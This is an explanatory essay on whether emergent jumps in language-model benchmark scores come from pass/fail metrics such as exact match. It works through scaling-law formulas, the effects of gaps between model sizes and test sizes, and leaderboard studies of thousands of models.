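# Do AI benchmarks jump together because they share a metric?

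## What are emergent jumps, and what does a metric do?

An emergent ability is a skill that small language models lack and larger ones have. As models grow, the test score for such a skill stays near zero or near chance level (the score that blind guessing would earn) over a range of sizes, then rises steeply. This pattern is called a jump, and researchers had listed more than a hundred of them by the end of 2022. Critics replied with the metric explanation, which holds that many jumps come from the metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score, while the underlying performance improves smoothly. The debate was still going on when *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reviewed it.

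### Tokens, loss and scaling laws

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the token that does come next. Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens, and this changes the score of a wrong sum. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a study of how language models add and subtract, notes that Llama 3 and OLMo 2 have single tokens for multi-digit numbers such as 147, while Gemma 2 splits numbers into single digits.

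Per-token loss measures how badly a model predicted a token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.9 gives 0.11. A model's pre-training loss is its average per-token loss over the general text that developers train it on.

Pre-training loss falls regularly with scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and fitted their loss with the formula L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95. Similar formulas held for the amount of training data and computation, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Such a fitted formula is called a scaling law, though the word "law" slightly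 overstates how general it is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds a floor below which the loss cannot fall and treats the formula as a local empirical model, since its slope can differ between experimental regimes.

A smooth average does not determine how any one skill changes. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to weather, where a single day is much harder to forecast than a seasonal average. Its main example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 series of models. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion model got 8% and the 175-billion model got 80%. Kaplan's formula gives a drop in loss of only about 18% from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, though this extends the formula far beyond the model sizes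 on which he and his colleagues fitted it.

### Five ways to score an answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions together with a metric. To draw a curve, researchers run the benchmark on a model series, a set of models of increasing size, usually from one developer. Most of the 2022 work used few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few solved examples before the question but gets no further training on the task. Most of the curves came from two collections, BIG-Bench and MMLU. BIG-Bench is a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, with a chance level of 25%.

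Exact match, the strictest of the common metrics, gives 1 if the model's output is identical to the target and 0 otherwise. Multiple-choice accuracy gives 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. Both are pass/fail metrics that give no partial credit.

Suppose a model answers 15 + 23 with 37. The correct answer is 38, so exact match gives 0, as it would for 4,000,000 or the word "blue". Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) makes the same point with an answer that is off by one digit and another that is off by a billion.

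Token edit distance counts the tokens that must be substituted, added or deleted to turn the output into the target, so lower is again better. If each digit is one token, 37 needs one substitution to become 38, so its distance is 1, while 91 has a distance of 2. If three models of increasing size answer 91, 37 and 38, their edit distances fall steadily from 2 to 1 to 0, but their exact-match scores are 0, 0 and 1.

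However, the partial credit depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. If 37 and 91 are each a single token, both are one substitution away from 38, and edit distance becomes a pass/fail metric again. Edit distance also doesn't track numerical closeness. If each digit is a token, 37 and 98 are equally far from 38, though 37 is off by 1 and 98 by 60. Examples like these give some support to the 2025 survey's view that the suitability of token edit distance for arithmetic is questionable.

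Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the right answer, summed over the answer's tokens, regardless of what the model wrote. Values closer to zero are better. If the right answer is 38 and two models both write 37, both score zero on exact match. But if one gave 38 a probability of 1% and the other gave it 30%, their log-likelihoods are −4.6 and −1.2. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports measurements of this kind on arithmetic and on a question about who the first and second presidents of the United States were. In both cases, the loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with model size. On the presidents question, tiny models gave the right names hardly any probability, larger ones gave most of it to George Washington for both, and only the largest distinguished between the two. So the answers can look quite different to a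 reader at different model sizes, even when the loss improves smoothly.

The Brier score is roughly the multiple-choice counterpart of log-likelihood for written answers. It is the sum, over all the options, of the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

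On a four-option question, a model that gives the correct option no probability and splits its probability evenly between two wrong ones has a Brier score of 1.5. If a larger model spreads its probability evenly over all four options, the score halves to 0.75, but the model is still only guessing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) therefore argues that a decline in the score on such a question counts as progress only once the score falls below 0.75.

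Token edit distance, log-likelihood and the Brier score are continuous metrics, meaning that they register small changes in a model's output or probabilities, which pass/fail metrics can miss. Those changes may not be progress at the task, so each case needs its own argument that they are.

### The 2022 definition

Wei, Tay and colleagues popularised the term "emergent" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They took the general idea that quantitative changes in a system can cause qualitative changes in its behaviour from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Their own definition is narrower. An ability is emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present ...". For few-shot tasks, they test whether the performance curve is near random up to some scale and substantially above random after it. They mostly measured scale by training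 computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a computer carries out during training.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), which set out the metric explanation, identifies two properties of emergent abilities. Sharpness means that an ability seems to go from absent to present at once. Unpredictability means that the scale at which this happens seems impossible to foresee. A jump can be sharp but predictable if someone knows in advance the scale at which it will occur. Wei and colleagues inferred the unpredictability from the flat part of the curve, because scores near zero show no trend to extrapolate.

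*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also objects that the definition describes the shape of a graph and leaves out the mechanism inside the model. If developers had built only large models, nobody would know how small ones perform, and the same abilities would not look emergent. This seems right, and it limits what the evidence can show, because a jump is a property of a model series, a benchmark and a metric taken together.

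Wei and colleagues warned that scoring long answers by exact match may make a build-up of small gains look like emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the answers was already improving at model sizes where the scores were still flat. But they judged the metric an incomplete explanation, partly because classification tasks, which don't require long answers, also showed jumps.

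### Where the jumps came

The jumps on few-shot tasks in the 2022 catalogue come from five model series: GPT-3 from OpenAI, LaMDA and PaLM from Google, and Gopher and Chinchilla from DeepMind. The table lists some of the scales at which Wei and colleagues saw performance on a task rise above chance.

| Task | Model series | Training FLOP at onset | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classification | Gopher | 1.3 × 10²² | 7.1 billion |
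| Addition and subtraction, 3 digits | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| BIG-Bench arithmetic | LaMDA | about 10²³ | 68 billion |
| Addition and subtraction, 4–5 digits | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 5.0 × 10²³ | 70 billion |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
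| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

These figures are out of date. GPT-3 needed 13 billion parameters to get even a few three-digit sums right, whereas the four models in *Modular Arithmetic*, three of which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, solved 98.5% to 100% of simple additions and subtractions. Wei and colleagues warned that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, because better data or a better model design can lower it. They counted 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not.

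Some of the onsets coincide. GPT-3 first scored above the floor on the BIG-Bench arithmetic task, which includes two-digit multiplication, at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Wei and colleagues reported similar behaviour "at around the same model scale" on three tasks that have little to do with arithmetic: transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The coincidence on MMLU is more striking because its average covers subjects from mathematics to law. In the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla families, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

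Other abilities emerge at very different scales. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models scored at chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can identify the intended meaning of a word. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, suggested that the model's design might be the cause. PaLM then beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without a major design change. That is roughly a hundred times the computation at which GPT-3 began to add three-digit numbers. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) said that the scale at which an ability emerges can differ between tasks and between models.

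Many BIG-Bench tasks never jumped. Two of the 2022 paper's co-authors sorted all 210 by hand, because any rule for what counts as "near random" would have been somewhat subjective. By their lists, 67 tasks were emergent, 58 improved smoothly and 45 stayed flat in every model. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, some because they had too few examples. No kind of task stood out clearly as prone to jumps, and arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share of emergent tasks.

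The largest clusters appear in Wei's (2022) *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which groups abilities by the model that first showed them. It lists 15 BIG-Bench tasks under GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, 25 under PaLM with 540 billion, and 44 MMLU subjects under Chinchilla with 70 billion. But these model series had wide gaps. The next smaller GPT-3 model had 13 billion parameters and used one-fourteenth of the computation, and the next smaller Chinchilla model had 7 billion and used about one sixty-sixth. Any MMLU subject that rose above chance between those two Chinchilla models was listed under the larger one. The abilities therefore cluster partly because few models were tested. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) observes that so few points can also make a smooth but fast rise look like a break.

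The tasks in these clusters also share scoring methods. All 44 MMLU subjects use multiple-choice accuracy, and Wei and colleagues scored word unscrambling and one of the arithmetic tasks by exact match. If accuracy on all 44 subjects first rises above chance in the same model, those rises might be 44 separate signs that something in the model has changed. But a single factor, such as a shared pass/fail metric, might also move all the scores together, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

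## How can steady improvement look like a sudden jump?

An answer of several tokens passes an exact-match test only if every token is right. A model can therefore get steadily better at single tokens for a long time before its score rises above zero. Schaeffer and colleagues turned this idea into a formula in their 2023 paper, and the formula can also be used to calculate how fast the loss on a task must fall for the score to jump.

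### From per-token loss to exact match

Let N be the number of parameters in a model, and suppose that the per-token loss on a task's answers falls smoothly as models grow:

L = (c/N)^a

The constant c is the model size at which the loss equals 1, and the exponent a sets how fast the loss falls. A model ten times larger has a tenth of the loss if a is 1, and about a third if a is 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues chose this formula as an illustration and don't require the loss to follow it exactly.

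Since the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it, undoing the logarithm gives the probability p of a correct token:

p = exp(−L) = exp(−(c/N)^a)

As N grows, the loss approaches 0 and p approaches 1. Now suppose that the answer has k tokens. If each is right with probability p, whatever happens to the others, the probability that all k are right is p multiplied by itself k times:

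p^k = exp(−k(c/N)^a)

Ignoring missing or surplus tokens, token edit distance is the number of wrong tokens. Its average is k(1 − p), which we can calculate without multiplying the tokens' probabilities together. The table compares the two metrics for a five-token answer, with a = 1 and c = 1 billion parameters.

| Parameters | Loss per token | One token right (p) | All five right (p^5) | Average edit distance |
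|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 3.2 |
| 3 billion | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 1.4 |
| 10 billion | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| 30 billion | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.2 |

The smallest model gets nearly two in five tokens right but the whole answer right less than 1% of the time. A model with 300 million parameters would have an edit distance of 4.8 and an exact-match rate of about 6 in 100 million. Growing from 300 million to 1 billion parameters removes 1.7 wrong tokens per answer, and so does growing from 1 billion to 3 billion. On exact match, the first gain barely changes the score, while the second raises it from under 1% to 19%.

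The same multiplication applies if k counts the steps of a longer problem. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) describes a possible case, in which the average scores of 19 models on Korean reasoning problems looked emergent. A linear trend fitted without the five best models predicted the accuracy of larger models at every step except the last. In one part of the benchmark, the last step was a simple division, which is unlikely to be an emergent skill, so the paper suggests that errors had built up over the earlier steps. Wei and colleagues had objected that all-or-nothing scoring of the final answer doesn't explain why the quality of intermediate steps suddenly rises above random. The Korean problems apparently showed no such rise, though the build-up of errors remains a hypothesis.

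### Errors that come together

Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that tokens are not independent, and in an appendix that a constant error rate per token is "empirically false". They still assume independence because the resulting curves look like the published ones. They assume a constant error rate because modelling how errors depend on one another was beyond the scope of their paper.

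The exact-match rate can depend heavily on whether token errors are independent. Suppose a model gets 90% of tokens right on five-token answers. If errors are independent, it gets 59% of answers exactly right. If all the errors fall on a few hard questions, on which every token is wrong, the rate is 90%. If no answer contains more than one error, it is 50%. For a model that gets 37% of tokens right, the rate is 0.7% if errors are independent, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 37%. So the long flat part of the curve partly depends on errors being spread out. If they cluster, small models score visibly above zero and the jump shrinks.

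Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) reach nearly the same formula without assuming independence in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They multiply the probabilities of each token in the correct answer, given that the earlier tokens were right, to get the probability that a model sampling its output at random will produce that answer. Tokens can differ in difficulty because each has its own constant, and these constants add up. The derivation still assumes that one correct answer is far more likely than any other, that the loss on every token falls with the same exponent, and that a strong enough model would get the question right every time.

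### Too few questions, too few models

The multiplication makes small models' success rates tiny, and a benchmark may be too small to detect them. A test with 100 questions can only give scores in steps of 1%. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this to tossing a coin once, which can only suggest that the coin always lands heads or never does. The 1-billion-parameter model in the table has a true success rate of 0.7%, so it would score exactly zero on about half of all 100-question tests (0.993^100 ≈ 50%). It would need about 430 questions to have a 95% chance of getting at least one right. The 300-million-parameter model would average one correct answer in about 17 million questions. Small tests affect edit distance much less, because 100 five-token answers contain 500 tokens and the 1-billion-parameter model gets about 184 of them right.

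Hu and colleagues sample more answers to each question instead of adding questions. Their method, PassUntil, generates answers until one passes and then divides the number of passes by the number of attempts. If the first pass comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000. With a limit of around 100,000 attempts per question, they found success rates on the order of 1 in 100,000 in small models that would score zero on an ordinary test. The method doesn't yet work for multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses hide any small improvement. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts is also useless for most purposes. The finer measurement provides a trend to extrapolate, so it is better evidence about whether a jump is predictable than about whether small models have the ability.

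Steady improvement can also look sudden when there are large gaps in size between models. When Schaeffer and colleagues did their work, OpenAI offered four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. In the worked example, the exact-match rate rises from 0.7% to 83% when a model with 1 billion parameters is made 26 times larger, so nearly the whole rise could fall between two neighbouring models.

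In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that performance might rise smoothly if the models tested were close enough in size. But he argues that it would still be flat below some size, and that extending the flat line would not predict the rise. This is a fair argument that gaps between model sizes don't fully explain the jump. It has less force where the line is flat only because the test was too small to record rare successes.

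### Choosing the top answer

Classification tasks need a separate explanation because they may not require a long answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how standard evaluation software scores a multiple-choice question. The software takes the probability the model gives each option, ignores any other text the model might have produced, and rescales the options' probabilities so that they add up to 1. Accuracy then depends only on which option has the highest probability.

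Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. It scores 1 if the other three have 0.2 each, but 0 if one of them has the remaining 0.6. The model always scores 1 when the correct option is above 0.5, and always scores 0 when it is below 0.25, since at least one other option must then have more. Between those values, the score depends on how the model divides the rest of the probability among the wrong options. If one of them has nearly all of it, a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 for the correct option is enough to change the score from 0 to 1.

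This makes the score on a single question discontinuous, but a benchmark averages over many questions. If each of 100 questions flips from wrong to right at a different model size, the average climbs one point at a time, without a visible jump. For a benchmark to jump, many questions have to flip within a narrow range of sizes. The 2023 paper's illustration uses one probability curve for the whole task, as if every question flipped together. It also starts from a score of zero, while real multiple-choice curves start near chance. So the argument is weaker for multiple choice than for arithmetic, where the probability of getting a single question right starts low and rises smoothly.

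Scores also track training computation less closely when they depend on the wrong options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured the correlation between training computation and the score on each question in five model families. On ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice reasoning benchmark, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct answer. Only about 40% did once the researchers rescaled the probabilities to the listed options, because larger models tend to give more probability to the wrong options as well as the right one, and by very uneven amounts. Picking the top option lowered the correlations further, but much of the loss had already happened. The Brier score removes the sudden flip from 0 to 1 but doesn't restore the lost correlation, because it also depends on the wrong options.

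### How steep can the rise be?

The calculations that follow go beyond those of Schaeffer and colleagues, but they use only the formula for p^k. Longer answers don't produce steeper jumps if steepness is judged on a logarithmic size axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples of size. Raising k from one token to five has the same effect in the formula as multiplying c by 5^(1/a), so the curve moves towards larger models and keeps its shape. With a = 1, a 5-billion-parameter model gets all of a five-token answer right 37% of the time, which is how often a 1-billion-parameter model gets one token right.

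Edit distance has the same steepness, since its curve is the one-token curve turned upside down and stretched vertically. So in this model, exact match delays the improvement without making it steeper. The two metrics look different on a chart because the edit distance of small models is already falling while their exact-match score is still near zero.

The exponent a controls how steeply the score rises with model size. The score reaches 10% when k(c/N)^a falls to 2.303 and 90% when it falls to 0.105. The first number is 21.9 times the second, so model size has to grow by a factor of 21.9^(1/a) to raise the score from 10% to 90%, whatever k and c are.

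| Exponent a | Growth in model size from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 times |
| 1 | 22 times |
| 0.5 | about 480 times |
| 0.076 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ times |

The last row uses the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to the loss on general text. With that exponent, a model at 10% would have to become hundreds of quadrillions of times larger to reach 90%, so no one would ever see a jump. By contrast, slides from Stanford's ReFORM Reading Group (2026) illustrate a "very discontinuous" curve with an exponent of 10, where the model has to become only 1.4 times larger. A pass/fail metric therefore produces a steep jump only if the loss on the task itself falls quickly with size.

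GPT-3 scored 8% on three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Putting these scores into the formula gives an exponent of about 0.93, roughly twelve times the one for general text. The same curve gives about 0.5% at 6 billion parameters, consistent with the rates under 1% that smaller models achieved. This is a loose check, since a curve with two free constants will always fit two points. But it suggests that the total loss on an answer fell by about 91% between the two largest models, while Kaplan's formula gives a fall of 18% for general text.

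Some of that difference is expected, because a sum has one right answer, whereas general text contains many words that no model could predict, which limits how far the average loss can fall. But the metric can't explain why the loss on sums fell so fast, so the jump is partly due to how models learn addition.

There is some evidence that scores on real benchmarks follow curves of this shape. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted the same kind of formula to twelve benchmarks, using training computation instead of model size. For multiple-choice tasks, they first rescaled accuracy so that chance counted as zero. Their fits predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation, and were off by about 2 percentage points on average. However, they offer no mechanism for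 the formula, and they fitted it only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. The results therefore reveal little about the flat part of a curve, which is what makes a jump surprising. The average curve is also wider than the table suggests if the questions share an exponent but differ in difficulty, so that they become solvable at different model sizes.

The formula fails in some cases. On certain tasks, Hu and colleagues found that success rates accelerated with model size more than any fixed exponent allows, and they ruled out one explanation based on multi-step answers. The loss may not fall smoothly either. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token itself, during training and across model sizes. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), the loss on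 single answer tokens in an artificial task stayed level and then dropped within a short stretch of training. When p itself jumps, p^k also jumps, so the metric is no longer the main cause.

### Does the logarithmic axis create the jump?

Charts of emergent abilities usually plot model size on a logarithmic axis, and some critics have argued that the curves would look smooth on a linear one. Wei responded by redrawing one of the 2022 curves on a linear axis, and the steep rise between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters remained, though it was harder to read. He also defended the logarithmic axis as the natural choice because developers increase model size by multiples. Each PaLM model was about eight times the size of the one before, and each LaMDA model was roughly twice the size of the one before.

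The worked example supports most of his answer. Its exact-match rate reaches 10% at 2.2 billion parameters, 50% at 7.2 billion and 90% at 47 billion. On a linear axis ending at 50 billion, the rise from 10% to 50% takes up a tenth of the width, and the rise from 50% to 90% takes up most of the rest. The early rise therefore looks steeper than on a logarithmic axis. But the critics are right about the flat part. The linear axis squeezes all the models below 2.2 billion parameters into the first 4% of the chart, so the curve seems to start climbing almost at once, and a reader could easily miss that smaller models had made no visible progress. On either axis, the model has to grow 22-fold to get from 10% to 90%.

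## Why would many benchmarks jump at the same scale?

When two benchmarks jump together, both scores stay flat and then rise steeply at about the same model size. A shared pass/fail metric can explain why both curves are flat and then steep, but it doesn't by itself explain why they rise at the same size, because the scoring rule doesn't set the model size at which a score starts to rise.

### Same metric, staggered jumps

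In the formula from the previous section, a model with N parameters gets all k tokens of an answer right with probability exp(−k(c/N)^a). Here c is the model size at which the per-token loss on the task equals 1, and a sets how fast that loss falls. The probability reaches 50% when k(c/N)^a equals 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Solving for N gives the half-way size:

N½ = c × (k/0.693)^(1/a)

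The half-way size therefore grows as k^(1/a). If a is 1, a task with answers four times as long jumps at four times the model size. If a is 0.5, it jumps at 16 times the size, and if a is 2, at twice the size. Tasks with the same exponent have curves with the same shape on a logarithmic axis, so exact match would produce similar jumps at different model sizes.

The half-way size is also proportional to c, which depends on how hard the task is. If a model has to be ten times larger to reach a loss of 1 on translation than on addition, translation jumps at ten times the size, even when the answers are equally long. A steeper fall in the loss reduces the effect of length but not the effect of c. With an exponent of 10, making the answers four times as long raises the half-way size by a factor of only 1.15, while making c ten times as large still raises it tenfold.

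GPT-3's addition scores rise in the expected order, with four- and five-digit sums leaving the floor one model size later than three-digit sums. Assuming one token per digit and the exponent of about 0.93 that fits three-digit addition, two more digits should delay the jump by less than a factor of two in model size. The observed factor is 13, but that is the size gap between the two largest models, so the true delay could have been much smaller.

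Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't determine when a benchmark jumps either. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du et al. (2024) scored HellaSwag, RACE, WinoGrande and MMLU by accuracy. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* names only MMLU of these four among the benchmarks that stayed near random and then improved abruptly. It also names GSM8K, a set of maths word problems with open-ended answers. So benchmarks scored by the same metric can improve in different ways, and abrupt improvement isn't limited to one answer format.

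### How a sparse model series lines up the jumps

Jumps at different scales can still look simultaneous if the tested models are far apart in size. Schaeffer and colleagues list testing too few large models as one of three causes of apparent emergence, but they do not work out how this affects when scores jump on several tasks. The table illustrates the effect with scores calculated from their formula, not measured, using a = 1 and c = 1 billion for the four GPT-3 sizes from the previous section.

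| Parameters | 5-token answers | 20-token answers | 80-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 billion | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.3 billion | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 6.7 billion | 47% | 5% | 0% |
| 175 billion | 97% | 89% | 63% |
| Half-way size | 7 billion | 29 billion | 115 billion |

The tasks with 20-token and 80-token answers both seem to jump at 175 billion parameters, although the 80-token task needs a model four times as large to reach its halfway point. A task with any answer length from 20 to about 120 tokens would seem to jump there too, because it would score about 5% or less at 6.7 billion parameters and more than 50% at 175 billion. The five-token task doesn't, because most of its early rise happens between the 6.7-billion-parameter model and the next smaller one.

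Testing a few more model sizes would show the two long tasks improving at different scales. At 13 billion parameters, the 20-token task would score 21% and the 80-token task 0.2%. At 50 billion, they would score 67% and 20%. In a series where each model is about twice the size of the last, as in LaMDA's, the two tasks would reach 50% two models apart.

Unrelated tasks will often jump at the same scale by chance in such a series. Suppose their half-way sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic axis between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The gap between the two largest models covers 53% of that axis. Two tasks have a 39% chance of falling into the same gap, and three tasks have a 17% chance. With 20 evenly spaced models, the chance for two tasks would be about 5%.

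Chance coincidences are easier to find when there are many tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench has 220 tasks, which researchers can combine with several metrics and model families. They suspect that researchers who claimed emergence often failed to correct for so many comparisons. A researcher who searches all these combinations for jumps and then groups the jumps by model size will find some that coincide even if nothing connects the tasks.

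Even the 44 MMLU subjects that Wei listed under Chinchilla may have risen above chance at different scales within the tenfold gap between Chinchilla and the next smaller model tested.

### Thousands of models on one leaderboard

If gaps between models cause the coincidences, a chart with many more models should have fewer coincidences. In *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024) objected that evaluations often drew on only three to 30 data points. They used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that runs each model through the same benchmarks with the same software. Their January 2024 snapshot has 1,186 models with 10 million to 180 billion parameters.

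The six benchmarks were ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. For each one, Sun and colleagues fitted a generalized additive mixed model, a regression that estimates the shape of a smooth curve from the data. Here the curve related the logarithm of the score to the logarithm of the parameter count. The regression also shifts the curve up or down for each architecture, so that a generally strong architecture doesn't distort its shape.

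The curves for GSM8K and WinoGrande were close to straight lines, while those for ARC and HellaSwag rose, wavered and levelled off. TruthfulQA scores fell among the smallest models, then rose, and ended lower than they began. Sun and colleagues concluded that the abilities don't appear suddenly, because the curves have no initial flat stage. But they also report that MMLU, which has one of the best-known jumps, stayed flat until about 1.3 billion parameters.

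According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Sun and Wang's extended version, published in 2025, adds a second snapshot with 4,569 models on six harder benchmarks: IFEval, BBH, MATH Level 5, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro. That is nearly all of the leaderboard's second edition, which, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), had 4,576 models when it closed in March 2025. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the canonical sharp transition.

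Model size did strongly affect scores on the benchmarks. Gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier set and about 84 billion on the harder one, and scores on IFEval, MuSR and MATH Level 5 declined. Sun and Wang call the overall pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

This result counts against a simple version of the metric explanation, in which a pass/fail metric is enough to make a curve jump. The leaderboard relied heavily on such metrics. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that BBH, for example, consists of 23 BIG-Bench tasks selected to have multiple-choice or exact-match grading. If the metric alone produced jumps at a fixed model size, data from thousands of models should have made them easier to see.

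The missing jumps are weaker evidence against jumps within a single model series, because parameter count is a poor common scale for models from different developers. LLaMA-13B can beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training computation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* attributes this to more training tokens and better data filtering. If each model family jumps at a different parameter count, the average across families rises gradually.

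Suppose eight families have the same number of models at each size. Each family jumps from 25% to 65% in a single step, one at 1 billion parameters, the next at 2 billion, and so on up to 128 billion. The average over all the models then rises steadily, by 5 points per doubling in size. Sun and colleagues' adjustment for architecture wouldn't reveal the jumps, because it moves a curve up or down, while these families differ in the size at which they jump.

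The fitting method also makes a jump harder to see. A smooth curve can contain a flat stretch and a steep one, but it rounds off any break between them. Taking the logarithm of the score stretches the bottom of the scale, so a rise from 1% to 2% looks as large as one from 40% to 80%. Sun and colleagues say that abilities appear in models with as few as 10 million parameters, but a score above zero isn't enough to show an ability, because guessing alone lifts a multiple-choice score well above zero.

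The 1,186 models in the first snapshot cover the range of sizes less densely than one might expect from their number. About 63% were fine-tuned, meaning that someone had trained an existing model further, and 54% had the Llama architecture. A fifth of all the models had between 6.53 and 6.65 billion parameters, while the largest fifth ranged from 12.85 to 180 billion. Only about two dozen models (2%) had between 35 and 80 billion. Many of the models are probably variants of a few base models, so they add little information about what happens between sizes.

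Sun and colleagues tried to correct for the uneven mix of architectures by rescaling the scores, and got similar results. A separate set of 65 models gave broadly consistent findings. Neither check puts the families on a common scale of training computation. When the researchers fitted the types of training separately, the MMLU curve for models without further training hovered around zero, meaning that size had little visible effect. But MMLU scores rose steeply with scale within the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla families, which suggests that mixing families can hide even a large effect.

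The leaderboard studies are therefore evidence against a single parameter threshold at which models of every kind acquire an ability. They can't show whether scores would jump if one developer trained models of many closely spaced sizes on the same data. Sun and colleagues also caution that their findings don't "necessarily negate the concept entirely".

### Other reasons for a shared timing

Jumps on several benchmarks can appear to start at closer model sizes if the test sets are similar in size. A model usually gets its first correct answer on an exact-match test with n questions when its success rate reaches about 1 in n. In the formula with a = 1, the model reaches that rate at a size of kc/ln(n). For 20-token answers (k = 20) and c = 1 billion, that is 4.3 billion parameters on a test with 100 questions and 2.2 billion on one with 10,000.

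So a hundredfold difference in test size moves the start by only a factor of two. The leaderboard's first six datasets range from 817 to 70,000 questions, which would shift the start by a factor of only 1.7. Similar test sizes can't make tasks that differ greatly in length or difficulty jump at the same scale.

On multiple-choice tests, random guessing can hide a small gain. MMLU has 15,908 questions across 57 subjects, or about 279 per subject. A model that guesses on every question has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points in each subject, so its score has to reach about 30% before it is clearly distinguishable from the 25% expected by chance. Gains just above chance are similarly hard to detect in all the subjects, which may make the flat stretches in their scores look flatter and more alike than they are.

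A single skill that many benchmarks require could have a much larger effect. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of the law questions and 70% of the biology questions on a test, but hasn't learned to give its choice as the letter A, B, C or D. It scores 25% in both subjects. Once it learns the format, and guesses when it doesn't know the answer, it scores 55% in law and about 78% in biology. Both scores jump at the same model size, even if knowledge of law and biology grew slowly over a wide range of sizes.

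Replacing accuracy with the Brier score wouldn't remove this jump, because the probabilities of the four letters themselves change. The log-likelihood of the right answer written out in words might reveal the earlier growth in knowledge. So a test for this cause has to change the answer format as well as the metric. If this is the cause, the jumps should also be larger in subjects that the model knows better.

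Many benchmarks may jump at the same scale because they all require models to learn from the examples in a few-shot prompt. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes experiments by Lu and colleagues (2023) on 22 tasks with models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families. Without examples in the prompt, the models scored only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. One tested memory of facts about Hinduism, and the other tested grammar with nonsense words.

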